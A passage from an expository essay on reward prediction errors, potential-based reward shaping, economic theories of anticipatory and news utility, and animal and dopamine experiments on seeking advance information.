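False hope occurs when the tone plays but no juice follows. The error is 8.1 at the tone and −10 two steps later, when the juice fails to come. The −10 is discounted to −8.1, so the errors sum to zero, the same as the reward. A learner that found a way to play itself the tone would gain 8.1 and then lose 8.1. More generally, a later disappointment cancels whatever a learner gains by inflating a prediction once. This holds as long as falls in value count as much as rises, every change in value registers as an error, the outcome arrives before the sum ends, and errors are discounted at the same rate as values.

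### Rewards for getting closer

Engineers arrived at the same sum while trying to speed up learning. Learning is slow when a task gives reward only at the end, so they often add small rewards for progress along the way, which they call reward shaping. These added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In one example, described in Klassen's lecture slides on shaping (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

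In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to the reward on each step. Riding towards the goal then adds reward, and riding away subtracts the same amount. The best behaviour stays the same whatever potential the designer chooses, because the added rewards telescope to −Φ(start). Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of added reward for moving between states preserves the best behaviour in every environment.

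If the designer uses the learner's own value V as the potential, the shaped reward is r + γV(next) − V(now), which is the prediction error. Schulman and colleagues note this and add that if V is correct, every state in the reshaped task has a value of zero. A learner that treats its prediction errors as rewards is therefore shaping its reward harmlessly, at least while its values are fixed.

A letter, though, changes what its reader knows without changing where she is. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the theorem to potentials that depend on everything the learner has seen so far. They prove that rewards for changes in such a potential do not change the best strategy for exploring and learning. So rewarding a learner for changes in its beliefs need not distort its choices, as long as it is also penalized when the potential falls. This guarantee applies when training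 selects among whole strategies for learning. For an ordinary learner that settles on one fixed way of behaving, their proof requires a potential that is bounded and never falls, which is not true of a predicted value. Lidayan and colleagues contrast their scheme with rewards for surprise, which can leave an agent stuck in front of a television that flips channels at random.

### Sweetness as a loan

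Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, uses potential-based shaping to explain why animals have both "liking" and "wanting", which Berridge and Robinson distinguish. Animals need nutrition from food, but the tongue responds to food at once, while the gut takes a long time to detect its nutrition, and by then the animal has done many other things. Dayan proposes that liking a taste is a preliminary estimate of the food's long-run value, and that the animal can cancel this estimate later.

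In his model, a sweet taste raises the potential, which ideally stays up until the gut signals the food's nutritional value and then drops to zero. If the food was as nourishing as it tasted, the nutritional reward cancels the drop and there is no error. If it was only sweet, no reward offsets the drop, so the error is negative.

Dayan simulated three flavours. The first had no sweetness and a nutritional worth of 2, and its learned value rose slowly to a high level. The second had a sweetness of 2 and no nutrition. Its value rose quickly, because the taste produced a false estimate of its worth, and then fell back to zero. The third had 1 of each, and its value rose quickly to the right level. These are predictions, since Dayan knows of no experiment that has compared such flavours directly, but some existing results fit them. In one experiment Dayan cites, sucralose, a sweetener without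 calories, released as much dopamine in the ventral striatum as sugar did. Other results suggest that how much animals go on eating depends more on what reaches the gut than on taste.

Dayan describes liking as a loan that the animal has to repay in good time. The animal also has to match the repayment to the right food, which is harder. When experimenters gave animals nourishing and empty pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals were poor at working out which pellet had fed them. An empty but tasty pellet could then keep part of its value because the animal attributes the other pellet's calories to it.

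He also sketches a more radical version with no underlying reward. In this version, evolution has given animals an estimate of something like how long they will live, and what we call rewards are changes in that estimate. A meal, for example, is good news about survival. The balance between rises and falls would then matter even more, because no separate reward would correct an estimate that went wrong.

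### When rises and falls count unequally

Suppose that falls count λ times as much as rises. A draw offers a prize R with chance p, so the correct value is pR. Winning brings a rise of (1 − p)R and happens with chance p. Losing brings a fall of pR and happens with chance 1 − p. The average effect of hearing the result is

p(1 − p)R − λ(1 − p)pR = p(1 − p)R(1 − λ)

For a prize of 10 at even odds, the average weighted change in predicted value is +1.25 if falls count half as much as rises, and −2.5 if they count twice as much. A learner with perfectly accurate predictions can therefore seek news or avoid it, depending on the weighting. The effect is largest at even odds. At a 90% chance of winning, the two figures shrink to +0.45 and −0.9. Economists who study news utility, the satisfaction or distress that comes from changes in one's expectations, usually assume that falls count for more.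 In dopamine neurons, rises could count for more because the neurons' firing rate has little room to fall.

The weighted total equals the ordinary sum of errors plus (1 − λ) times the total size of the falls. The ordinary sum telescopes as before, but the second part grows every time the value goes down and comes back up. The circling bicycle is the case where λ is zero.

This also affects whether a learner prefers to hear news in stages or all at once. Suppose a hint first moves the value from 5 to either 7.5 or 2.5, and the result then settles it. The average rise is 1.25 from the hint and 1.875 from the result, for a total of 3.125, compared with 2.5 when the result comes without a hint. The average falls are the same size. The hint increases the gain from 1.25 to 1.56 for the learner that counts falls at half weight. It increases the loss from 2.5 to 3.125 for the learner that counts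 falls double, so that learner would rather hear everything at once.

Unequal weights give no reason to prefer *early* news, however. If the prize is due in two steps and γ is 0.9, a letter today moves the value from 4.05 to either 8.1 or 0, an error of 4.05 or −4.05. Without the letter, the learner has an error of 5 or −5 when the prize comes or fails to come. Discounted over two steps, those errors are also worth 4.05 and −4.05. Such a learner might give up some reward to find out something it would otherwise never know, or to get a hint first, but it gains nothing by finding out sooner.

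The formula also assumes that the values stay correct, and that rises and falls matter unequally to the learner only afterwards. If the learning rule itself weights them unequally, the values shift. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that such a learner's value settles at an expectile, the point where the weighted rises and falls balance. When falls count half as much as rises, the even draw for 10 settles at a value of 6.67, because a win is then a rise of 3.33 and a loss is a fall of 6.67 that counts as 3.33. When falls count double, the value settles at 3.33.

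So an imbalance in the learning rule makes a learner too hopeful or too gloomy, and hearing the result all at once no longer brings any average gain or loss. But if the hopeful learner always gets the hint described above, its value for the draw settles at about 7.05 instead of 6.67, so it would choose a draw with a hint over one without.

### When false hope goes uncorrected

News can be attractive to a learner that weights good and bad news unequally, even when its predictions are perfectly calibrated. The other ways that good and bad news can fail to cancel out all require predictions that are wrong on average.

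One way for good news to outweigh bad is for an estimate to fall without registering an error. Suppose a man's prospects are worth 5, and every morning he reads a horoscope that raises his estimate to 8, which registers as 3 units of good news. Overnight the estimate drifts back to 5 without his noticing a disappointment, and the next morning it rises by 3 again. After ten days he has had 30 units of good news, though his prospects haven't changed and his estimate is back at 5. If each overnight fall had registered as bad news, the ten falls of 3 would have cancelled the 30 units.

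The telescoping sum fails here because he subtracts a smaller value on the second morning than he added on the first. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out that earlier proofs about shaping had assumed a potential that never changes. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the form that stays safe when the potential changes. On leaving a state, the learner has to subtract the same number it added on arriving, even if it has since revised its estimate of that state's value.

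Ordinary learning also revises values between visits, so Gershman has to assume that they are frozen or change slowly. He argues that an agent that learned more slowly to keep being pleasantly surprised would lose reward. That is probably right for an agent that acts on its mistaken values, but it is less convincing for the man with the horoscope, whose predicted value may be back at 5 before he has any decision to make.

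A second way is to stop counting before the outcome arrives, which leaves the final-value term γⁿVₙ in the sum. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a program can finish a task in either of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ at 0.9, finishing in the first earns 900 and finishing in the second earns 109, so the program learns to prefer the state with no reward. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever the run ends, so that the last step cancels everything that earlier increases in potential added.

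People often have no such last step. A manager whose bonus depends on each year's rise in forecast sales, and who leaves before the sales are due, keeps the bonus from an inflated forecast. If the forecasts were calibrated, the manager could not gain this way on average, even by resigning right after good news, because bad news would sometimes come first and the losses would cancel the gains.

Disappointment can also arrive on time but count for too little. Schulman and colleagues deliberately give later errors less weight than the values imply, because this makes training less noisy. Suppose the values use a discount of 0.9 per step while the errors get a discount of only 0.5. The tone without juice then yields 8.1 at the start and −10 × 0.25 = −2.5 two steps later, a net gain of 5.6 from a reward of nothing. If κ (kappa) is the discount applied to the errors, the full sum is

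r₀ + κr₁ + κ²r₂ + … − V₀ + (γ − κ)(V₁ + κV₂ + κ²V₃ + …)

The last part is an extra reward for having high expectations. In the example, the tone has a value of 9 and the pause has a value of 10, so the extra reward is 0.4 × (9 + 0.5 × 10) = 5.6, the same number as before. Schulman and colleagues accept the risk because the extra discounting biases training only when the values are inaccurate.

Gershman suggests that overoptimistic people avoid information because they want to put off their negative errors for as long as possible. But waiting doesn't help if errors are discounted at the same rate as values. With a discount of 0.9 per step, someone who expects 8 from a prize due in two steps, when 5 would be correct, faces a fall of 2.43 if they learn the truth today. If they learn it on the day of the prize, they face a fall of 3, which also discounts to 2.43. Waiting helps only if later errors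 are discounted more heavily than values, or if the day of the prize never comes.

At the extreme, κ is zero and each action gets credit only for the error that immediately follows it, which is how the simple actor in the first section learns. If its lever still switches on the tone after the juice has stopped, the press gets no blame for the later disappointment, and the actor stops pressing only because the critic gradually lowers the value of the tone. The telescoping sum therefore doesn't keep this kind of learner from chasing false hope, and the learner stops only if the critic keeps correcting itself.

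## Economic theories in which beliefs themselves please or hurt

A learner that weights falls in value more heavily than rises has a reason to avoid some news, even when its predictions are perfect. Economists have reached similar conclusions about people by asking what changes if a belief can please or hurt by itself, apart from anything it helps a person to get.

In standard economic theory, beliefs do not please or hurt in themselves. Someone choosing under uncertainty multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Beliefs are the probabilities in this sum, and they matter only because they affect the choice. Molnar and Loewenstein (2022), in *Thoughts and Players*, date this view to the middle of the twentieth century. Leonard Savage let the probabilities be a person's own guesses but still used them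 only as weights. George Stigler, who pioneered the economics of information, assumed that information is worth only as much as it improves decisions. Someone who fits both accounts never turns down free information and gains nothing from a belief just because it is flattering.

Earlier economists took a broader view of what pleases and hurts people. Jeremy Bentham's list of pleasures and pains included those of reputation, memory, imagination and expectation. Molnar and Loewenstein suggest that later economists dropped these because beliefs, unlike food and housing, have no prices and are hard to measure. Writers such as Thomas Schelling, who observed that "we consume good news and bad news", later revived the idea.

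*Belief-based utility* is the satisfaction or distress that comes from holding or changing a belief. One kind, *anticipatory utility*, depends on how high a person's expectations are, as in savouring and dread. Another, *news utility*, depends on how much those expectations have just changed.

Suppose a man has had a medical test and will get the result in ten days. A good result is worth 10 to him and a bad one 0, and the chances are even. Nothing he does can change the result or what follows from it. In standard theory, he doesn't care whether he hears the result today or on the tenth day, or whether he hears it all at once or in two parts.

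### Savouring and dread

In studies that George Loewenstein published in 1987, most participants chose to put off a kiss from a film star or a fancy dinner, and to get unpleasant things over with quickly. If people simply discounted the future, they would want pleasant things soon and unpleasant things late. The choices were hypothetical, but Molnar and Loewenstein also describe an experiment with real electric shocks, in which some people took a stronger shock at once to avoid waiting for a weaker one. Loewenstein proposed that the wait itself has a utility. In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy built feelings about future events into a general theory of choice. According to Molnar and Loewenstein, the theory may help explain why people change their plans as an event approaches and why they overreact to small probabilities.

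Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, give a formula for how happy a person is at a given moment, which they call felicity. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

felicity(t) = memories + u(c(t)) + Ê[βu(c(t+1)) + β²u(c(t+2)) + …]

Here u(c) is the utility of what the person consumes in a period, β is a discount factor, and Ê is an average based on the person's own beliefs, right or wrong. Without the memories, this is the formula for value from the first section, with u(c) as the reward and β as γ. So if a person's mood followed anticipatory utility, it would in effect follow their own value estimate.

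The match no longer holds once the person makes choices. If a dinner is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, its value is 10 tonight and 8.1 if it is two days away, so a learner that maximises value eats tonight. A person who enjoys looking forward to the dinner and waits the two days gets 8.1 today, 9 tomorrow and 10 when they eat it, a total of 27.1. This favours waiting only if anticipating a dinner gives more pleasure than remembering one. In Brunnermeier and Parker's main formula, the two pleasures are equal, so nobody gains by postponing a dinner.

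Predicted value also halves when the chance of a reward halves. But savouring and dread depend mainly on how good or bad the outcome would be and little on its probability, according to Molnar and Loewenstein.

Whether the man awaiting his test result should ask for it now depends on how he feels while he doesn't know. Suppose he feels 10 a day if he is sure of a good result and 0 if he is sure of a bad one, and the two results are equally likely. If he hears today, he will feel 5 a day on average. If he also feels 5 while he waits, he is indifferent. If he is hopeful by temperament and feels 7 while he waits, he should wait, because hearing early would lower his average by 2 a day. If he is anxious and feels 3, he should ask for the result now.

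Hearing the news in pieces has no effect of its own on the hopeful man, because he doesn't mind how many times his belief changes. Suppose a nurse drops a hint that moves his chances to either 75% or 25%, and he feels 9 a day at the higher figure and 4 at the lower. The hint leaves him at 6.5 on average, between the 7 he gets from not knowing and the 5 he gets from knowing, because it gives him only part of the information.

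An overly optimistic belief, though, only benefits the man. If his feelings follow the odds and he believes his chances are 80%, he feels 8 a day instead of 5 and is 30 better off by the tenth day. If the result is then bad, anticipatory utility subtracts nothing for the disappointment. Since nothing he does depends on the belief, he would do best to be certain that all is well.

### The price of optimism

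People are not usually certain that all is well. Brunnermeier and Parker's explanation is that beliefs also guide decisions, and a person who acts on a rosy belief ends up worse off. They define well-being as a person's felicity averaged over a lifetime. *Optimal expectations* are the beliefs that make well-being as high as possible:

W = E[average over t of Ê(U at time t)]

The inner average uses the person's beliefs, because those determine how the person feels about the future. Actual outcomes follow the true probabilities, so the outer average uses those.

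Their main example is an investor who invests and looks forward to the proceeds in the first period, then spends them in the second. In a simple version, she can stake part of her savings on a venture that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it. Her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so each doubling is worth the same and losing everything is infinitely bad. If she believes the chance of success is q, her best stake is 2q − 1 of her savings. The table gives utility without discounting, in units of about a 1% change in wealth. Well-being is the average of the two columns before it.

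| Belief in success | Share staked | Anticipated utility | True average utility | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 61% | 22% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 40% | 8.2 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| 82% | 64% | 22.2 | −11.2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 36.8 | −29.1 | 3.8 |

Raising her belief from 60% to 61% adds 0.43 to her anticipation and lowers her real results by only 0.02. The loss is small because the correct belief leads her to the best stake, and small changes near that stake hardly affect her results. Her anticipation still rises noticeably, so Brunnermeier and Parker expect some optimism almost everywhere. As her belief moves further from the truth, the loss grows faster than the pleasure, and her well-being peaks at a belief of about 82%. She then stakes more than three times as much as she should and loses by it on average, but she has spent the first period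 looking forward to a large win.

The model implies that people are most optimistic when mistakes do little harm. Brunnermeier and Parker cite experiments in which people give more optimistic probabilities when their payoffs don't depend on them, and they note that weather forecasters are very accurate. They also assume that nobody can believe in something impossible. A person without a lottery ticket can't expect to win the lottery, so in their model it can be worth buying a ticket that loses money on average, because owning it lets the buyer enjoy the hope of winning.

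Optimal beliefs can differ even between identical people. In one of their market examples, an asset has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of investors think the chance is 82% and buy the asset, while the rest think it is 38% and bet against it. Both groups are wrong, and they are equally happy.

Brunnermeier and Parker describe the process that sets beliefs in their model as hard-wired and subconscious, not a decision to be optimistic, since people who knew about it could work out the truth. A temporal-difference learner has no such process, and its update rule never raises a value just because a higher one would be pleasant. For such a learner to have optimal expectations, a separate process would have to counteract the critic.

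### Why bad news spoils a rosy belief

Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, start from changes in belief. In their model, the utility of a period is

u(t) = m(c(t)) + Σ w(t,τ) × n(new beliefs about period τ, old beliefs about period τ)

The first term, m, is the ordinary pleasure of consumption. The function n equals the size of the change in beliefs about a period if they improve, and −λ times that size if they get worse. In this model λ is above 1, so bad news hurts more than good news of the same size pleases. The weight w is 1 for news about the present and may be lower for news about the future. A person tries to maximise the sum of u(t) over all periods, without discounting.

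Suppose that for the man with the test, λ is 2 and w is 0.6 for news he gets before the tenth day. The table gives the average news utility of several ways of finding out the result.

| How he finds out | Today | Tenth day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole result today | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Whole result on the tenth day | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Hint today (75% accurate), result on the tenth day | −0.75 | −1.88 | −2.63 |
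| Result on the tenth day, after always believing 80% | 0 | −7 | −7 |

He would rather hear today, because bad news hurts less when its consequences are ten days off. A temporal-difference learner that weights falls in predicted value more heavily than rises has no such preference, because it also discounts later errors when it adds them up. Kőszegi and Rabin don't apply this second discount, so the man gets the full benefit of hearing early. They acknowledge that strong discounting could undo the result, and that hardly anyone has studied how the impact of news depends on how far off its consequences are.

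The hint is worse than no hint because it may raise his hopes before a bad result, and the extra disappointment then outweighs the extra pleasure. Kőszegi and Rabin show that an early hint that is right with probability q helps only if w is less than 2q − 1. This limit is 0.5 for a 75% accurate hint and 0.1 for a 55% accurate one, so a weak enough hint does harm however small w is.

They find indirect support for this dislike of piecemeal news in an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters. People could bet up to $2 a round on a lottery that lost the stake two times out of three and otherwise paid 2.5 times the stake. They bet much less if they heard the result of each round than if they heard only the total of three rounds. The first group could also change their bets more often, but a later experiment by Charles Bellemare and colleagues separated the two effects and found that the frequency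 of news accounted for most of the difference.

Optimism makes a man worse off in this model. If he has always put his chances at 80%, he gains 2 from a good result and falls by 8 after a bad one, which counts as 16, so his average is −7. If he adopted that belief today, the good news of the change would offset only 1.8 of this. Pessimism leaves him better off. If he lowers his estimate to 20%, he loses 3.6 today, but the result then brings an average of +2, for a total of −1.6, compared with −2.5 if he waits with an accurate belief. So the same man should overestimate his chances if his pleasure comes from anticipation, but underestimate them if it comes from news.

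Kőszegi and Rabin rule out both tricks in their main model by requiring beliefs to be rational. In a web appendix, they let people start with any beliefs, since nobody is born with correct ones and adjusting beliefs also affects utility.

News utility resembles the prediction error but differs in two ways. Kőszegi and Rabin's formula also counts consumption utility in full, so a dinner that turns out exactly as expected still pleases, even though its prediction error is zero. The person in their model also foresees how news will feel and plans around it, whereas an actor trained by prediction errors just repeats whatever it did before a positive one.

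Lastly, the two measure a change in beliefs differently. The prediction error compares the old and new averages, while Kőszegi and Rabin compare the worst outcomes under the old and new beliefs, then the next worst, and so on. In their example, someone has even chances of spending 0 or 100 minutes with Johnny Depp and then learns that it will be 20 or 80. The average is still 50, so there is no prediction error. In their model, the person feels a gain of 20 because the worse outcome has improved and a loss of 20 because the better one has shrunk. With losses counting double, the news is unpleasant overall. They say that comparing averages would make little difference to most of their results, so this difference would be easy to remove.

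### Axioms for a prediction error

Economists who want to borrow the prediction error from neuroscience face the difficulty that nobody can observe how rewarding an outcome is to a brain or how much reward the brain expected. Researchers usually assume numbers for both and look for brain activity that fits, so they test the assumed numbers along with the hypothesis. In *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, Caplin and Dean (2008) instead looked for conditions that any prediction error must meet, whatever the numbers are.

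Let S(z, p) be the strength of a signal when a person receives prize z from a lottery p. Suppose the prizes are winning and losing $5. There are three axioms:

- If winning gives a stronger signal than losing after one lottery, it does so after every lottery in which both are possible. In symbols, S(z, p) > S(z′, p) implies S(z, q) > S(z′, q).
- If winning gives a stronger signal after a 25% chance of a win than after a 75% chance, then so does losing. In symbols, S(z, p) > S(z, q) implies S(z′, p) > S(z′, q).
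- A prize that was certain gives the same signal whatever it is.

With two prizes, some assignment of experienced and predicted rewards makes a signal a prediction error if and only if the signal meets all three conditions. With more prizes, the proof also needs continuity assumptions.

A signal that measured only surprise would violate the second axiom. A win would produce a stronger signal after a 25% chance of winning than after a 75% chance, but a loss would produce a stronger signal after the 75% chance, so the order would reverse.

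Caplin (2010), in *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, describes a brain-imaging test with these two prizes and five lotteries, whose chances of winning were 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Fourteen people took part, and the researchers excluded two for moving too much. They couldn't observe dopamine directly, so they measured activity in the nucleus accumbens, which receives a lot of dopamine. The activity satisfied the axioms, but the researchers had pooled everyone's data as if it came from one person, and Caplin notes that the result may be a blend of two signals with different timing and strength.

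Brain activity can also violate the axioms, which makes it more informative when they hold. In *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) found that activity in the anterior insula violated them, so it cannot be a reward prediction error, whatever values are assigned to the rewards. It may reflect how salient an outcome is. Activity in the same region correlated with people's happiness ratings in the gambling study described earlier, which is a difficulty for the view that people feel their prediction errors.

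The evidence on the nucleus accumbens is mixed. Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015), in *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, found no single reward prediction error signal in electrical recordings from the nucleus accumbens of epilepsy patients. Brain imaging measures blood flow and electrodes measure local voltage, so their results could differ without either being wrong about dopamine.

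Passing the test doesn't show whether the brain gives more weight to good news or to bad, which decides whether a calibrated learner would seek news or avoid it. In *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, Caplin and Dean stress that their axioms only rank rewards, so a response twice as large need not mean that the gap between reward and prediction was twice as large. For example, suppose a signal is the prediction error plus half its absolute value, as a crude stand-in for surprise. Rises then count for 1.5 times their size and falls for half, and the signal still satisfies all three axioms. The test would also miss much of the response to neutral surprises that Costa and colleagues found, because the experiment used for the test included no neutral surprises.

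*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes an experiment that first worked out each animal's utility function from its choices between gambles. The animals' dopamine responses to rewards followed marginal utility, the utility added by a little more reward at that point on the curve, rather than the physical amount. This is good evidence that the reward in the brain's prediction error is close to what economists mean by utility, at least for the rewards in that experiment.

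### Beliefs as internal rewards

None of these theories explains how beliefs come to please people. In *The value of beliefs*, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot (2020) propose that the brain treats some beliefs as rewards or punishments in their own right. Being sure of getting a grant would be an internal reward, and not knowing would be an internal punishment. They think people value both certainty and good prospects, and will sometimes ignore information to protect a belief they like.

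Their main evidence comes from monkeys. Dopamine neurons, and neurons in the lateral habenula, which also carry prediction errors, respond to more or less information than expected much as they do to more or less water. The ordinary prediction error, δ, doesn't explain this. If a cue signals that information about the water is coming, but not what that information will be, the expected amount of water stays the same and δ is zero. For the neurons to respond, the information must have some value in addition to that of the water.

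The letter in the first section raised V(next) in the prediction-error formula. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot propose that a belief adds to r itself. In the last section, gains from changes in value cancelled when the value came back down, but a reward for each moment spent holding a pleasant belief doesn't cancel when the belief turns out to be false. A learner with such a reward could gain from false hope even if it registered every disappointment in full.

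The orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps to value different kinds of reward, seems to treat water and information about it separately, since its neurons represent the amount of water and the information in different codes. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot suggest that this would let the brain adjust its appetite for information separately, as it does for food and water. To explain why evolution would reward mere beliefs, they cite the argument that confidence makes people try harder. Molnar and Loewenstein offer a similar explanation for the wish to be well thought of, but point out that changing a belief is usually easier than changing the world, so rewarding beliefs works only if something stops them from drifting too far from the truth.

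Critics can fairly object that utilities of this kind will fit almost any behaviour. If a man waiting for a result asks for it today, we can say he is anxious, and if he asks to wait, we can say he is enjoying his hopes. We can likewise explain too much cheer as savouring and too much gloom as bracing for bad news. *Why and When Beliefs Change* (2023) describes a change of belief as a transaction in which a person compares the utilities of the old belief and the new one. It is hard to think of a change of belief that this account would rule out, because the utilities include feelings as well as material gains and can shift when some outcome becomes more salient.

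Brunnermeier and Parker raise the same worry about theories in which people may believe anything, and answer it by tying beliefs to a single goal, the highest average well-being. That helps, although they also allow different weights on different periods and extra limits on what people can believe. Researchers could also check these theories by measuring beliefs without relying on behaviour. *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty* describes a project to test whether beliefs and preferences inferred from activity in the striatum match those inferred from people's choices. A mismatch would count against theories that make predictions about both.

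The best answer is in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. It derives a taste or distaste for information from loss aversion, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already proposed to explain choices about money, whereas Caplin and Leahy's model assumes that taste or distaste directly. Kőszegi and Rabin's model can also be tested, because it implies that if people will get the information eventually, getting all of it right away is never worse than any other schedule, for any λ above 1 and any w that doesn't shrink as the outcome approaches. A patient who knows that his result will come on the tenth day, and would pay the clinic not to tell him sooner, would contradict this prediction.

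## Animals that give up food for advance news

A patient who asks for a test result early may want to make plans, or to show the nurse that he isn't afraid. Animal experiments can rule out most such motives, because the experimenter can make the information useless, require the animal to give up food for it, and repeat the choice thousands of times.

The psychologist L. Benjamin Wyckoff began this line of work and published it in 1952. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) describes his procedure. A pigeon could peck a white key. In some periods pecking brought food every 30 seconds and in others it brought none, and the pigeon could not tell which kind it was in. If it stepped on a pedal, the key turned red in periods with food and green in periods without. The pedal brought no extra food, but the pigeons readily learned to press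 it. Psychologists call this an *observing response*.

Wyckoff's pigeons could save some pecking when the key was green. Later versions of the experiment removed that benefit. The animal chooses one of two options and then waits for food that may or may not come. The informative option immediately produces a cue that shows whether food is coming, while the cues after the uninformative option are unrelated to the outcome. Any food arrives without further effort, so the informative cue gives the animal only *non-instrumental information*, meaning information it can't use to change the outcome.

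A plain temporal-difference learner has no reason to seek advance news, because once its predictions are right, good and bad news cancel out on average. If food is worth 10, both options deliver it half the time, and the wait is too short for discounting to matter, the learner values both options and the uninformative cues at 5. If the informative option delivered food only 20% of the time, its value would be 2, and the learner would almost always choose the other option.

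### Two monkeys and a drink of water

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two macaques a choice between coloured targets on a screen. Whichever target a monkey looked at, it was equally likely to get a large drink (about 1 millilitre) or a small one (0.04 millilitres) a couple of seconds later. One colour led to a shape that showed which drink was coming, and the other led to a shape picked at random. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other nearly always chose it.

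The monkeys might have found a use for the information, perhaps by getting their mouths ready for a large drink. The experimenters therefore added a second cue, 1.5 seconds before the water, that always showed the size of the drink. The monkeys could now prepare equally well after either colour, but they still preferred the colour that let them know sooner. When the experimenters swapped the colours' meanings, the monkeys changed their choices to match.

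This preference for *early* news narrows the possible explanations. A learner that weights rises and falls in value unequally might give up reward for news it would otherwise never get, but, as the arithmetic showed, it gains nothing by getting the same news sooner. So for these monkeys, either not having the news must have made the wait worse in some way, or having it must have made the wait better.

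### What animals will pay

In the monkey experiment, the animals gave up no reward to get information, but pigeons will give up a great deal of food for it. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (Smith, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Stagner and Zentall in which pigeons chose between two options. The first turned on a red light 20% of the time, which was always followed by food, and a blue light the rest of the time, which never was. The second turned on either a green or a yellow light, and food followed each of them half the time. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, although the second gave two and a half times as much food on average.

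Smith and colleagues then varied the odds for ten hungry pigeons. In their simpler version, the signalled option led either to a light that was always followed by food or to ten seconds of darkness. The table shows how often the birds chose the signalled option once their behaviour had settled.

| Chance of food, signalled option | Chance of food, other option | Choices of the signalled option |
|---|---|---|
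| 50% | 50% | 89% |
| 25% | 50% | 87% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 79% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% |

In the third row, a bird gave up three quarters of the food it could have expected each time it chose the signalled option. Preference for the signalled option dropped clearly only in the last row, where the other option's light also meant certain food. Smith and colleagues attributed the remaining preference to habit, because pigeons without this training history had been indifferent between a signalled 50% chance and certain food.

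Pigeons will also give up food when the options differ in amount. In an experiment from Zentall's laboratory, pigeons preferred a 20% chance of ten pellets, with the outcome signalled in advance, to a guaranteed three. This preference gave them an average of two pellets instead of three.

*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results for other species. Starlings, like pigeons, prefer the informative option even when it provides only a fifth as much food as the other. Mice and monkeys prefer it too, and monkeys will give up some water for it. Rats give up food less readily. They have sacrificed at least 20% of their food in some experiments, but in several others where the informative option provided less, they showed no preference for it.

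Goldfish have shown no preference for information. The researchers who tested them argue that conditioning can't be enough to produce the preference, since it is widespread among animals, and that some species must have evolved a special mechanism for reducing uncertainty. One negative result is weak evidence for this. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, warns that apparent differences between species often come from the task. Rats did much worse than monkeys at learning a long series of discriminations when they had to tell objects apart by sight, but they rivalled the monkeys when they could use smell. Goldfish might likewise prefer information in a task that suited them better.

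### Dopamine and the offer of information

While their monkeys were choosing, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 neurons that fired like dopamine neurons and responded to water in the usual way. The neurons also responded to the cues as δ predicts.

The neurons also responded earlier, when a single target appeared and its colour showed whether the monkey would get information. Firing rose for the informative colour and dipped for the other, although both were followed by the same amount of water on average. The difference was modest. In a random pair of trials, one with each colour, a typical neuron fired more for the informative colour about 61% of the time. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information, and in the other monkey it was larger on days when that monkey chose information more often.

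The lateral habenula, a small structure that inhibits dopamine neurons, responds in the opposite direction from them. *Diverse sources of reward value signals in the basal ganglia nuclei* reports that its neurons fire more at a cue that means no reward and less at a cue that means reward. *Lateral habenula neurons signal step-by-step changes of reward prediction* (Lee and Hikosaka, 2022) found that these neurons track each change in predicted value through a series of events, much as a temporal-difference error would. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2011) reported that habenula neurons also signal errors in predicting information.

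In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave people and monkeys choices in which information competed with larger rewards. The two species traded one against the other in very similar ways. In the monkeys, habenula neurons signalled the combined value of information and reward, while neurons in the areas that feed into the habenula mostly signalled the two separately. The habenula also had a causal influence on the monkeys' decisions, which recordings alone can't show.

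Other neurons seem to handle information separately. *Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020) describes a network of the anterior cingulate cortex, striatum and pallidum in which some neurons become active when a reward is uncertain. Their firing increases until the information is due. When experimenters inactivated the parts of the striatum and pallidum that carry this signal, monkeys were worse at shifting their gaze to find out what was coming.

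There is good evidence that the brain gives a higher value to an offer of information. The recordings are weaker evidence of why it does, because anything that made a monkey value the informative option more would also raise δ when that option appeared.

### Whether good news counts for too much

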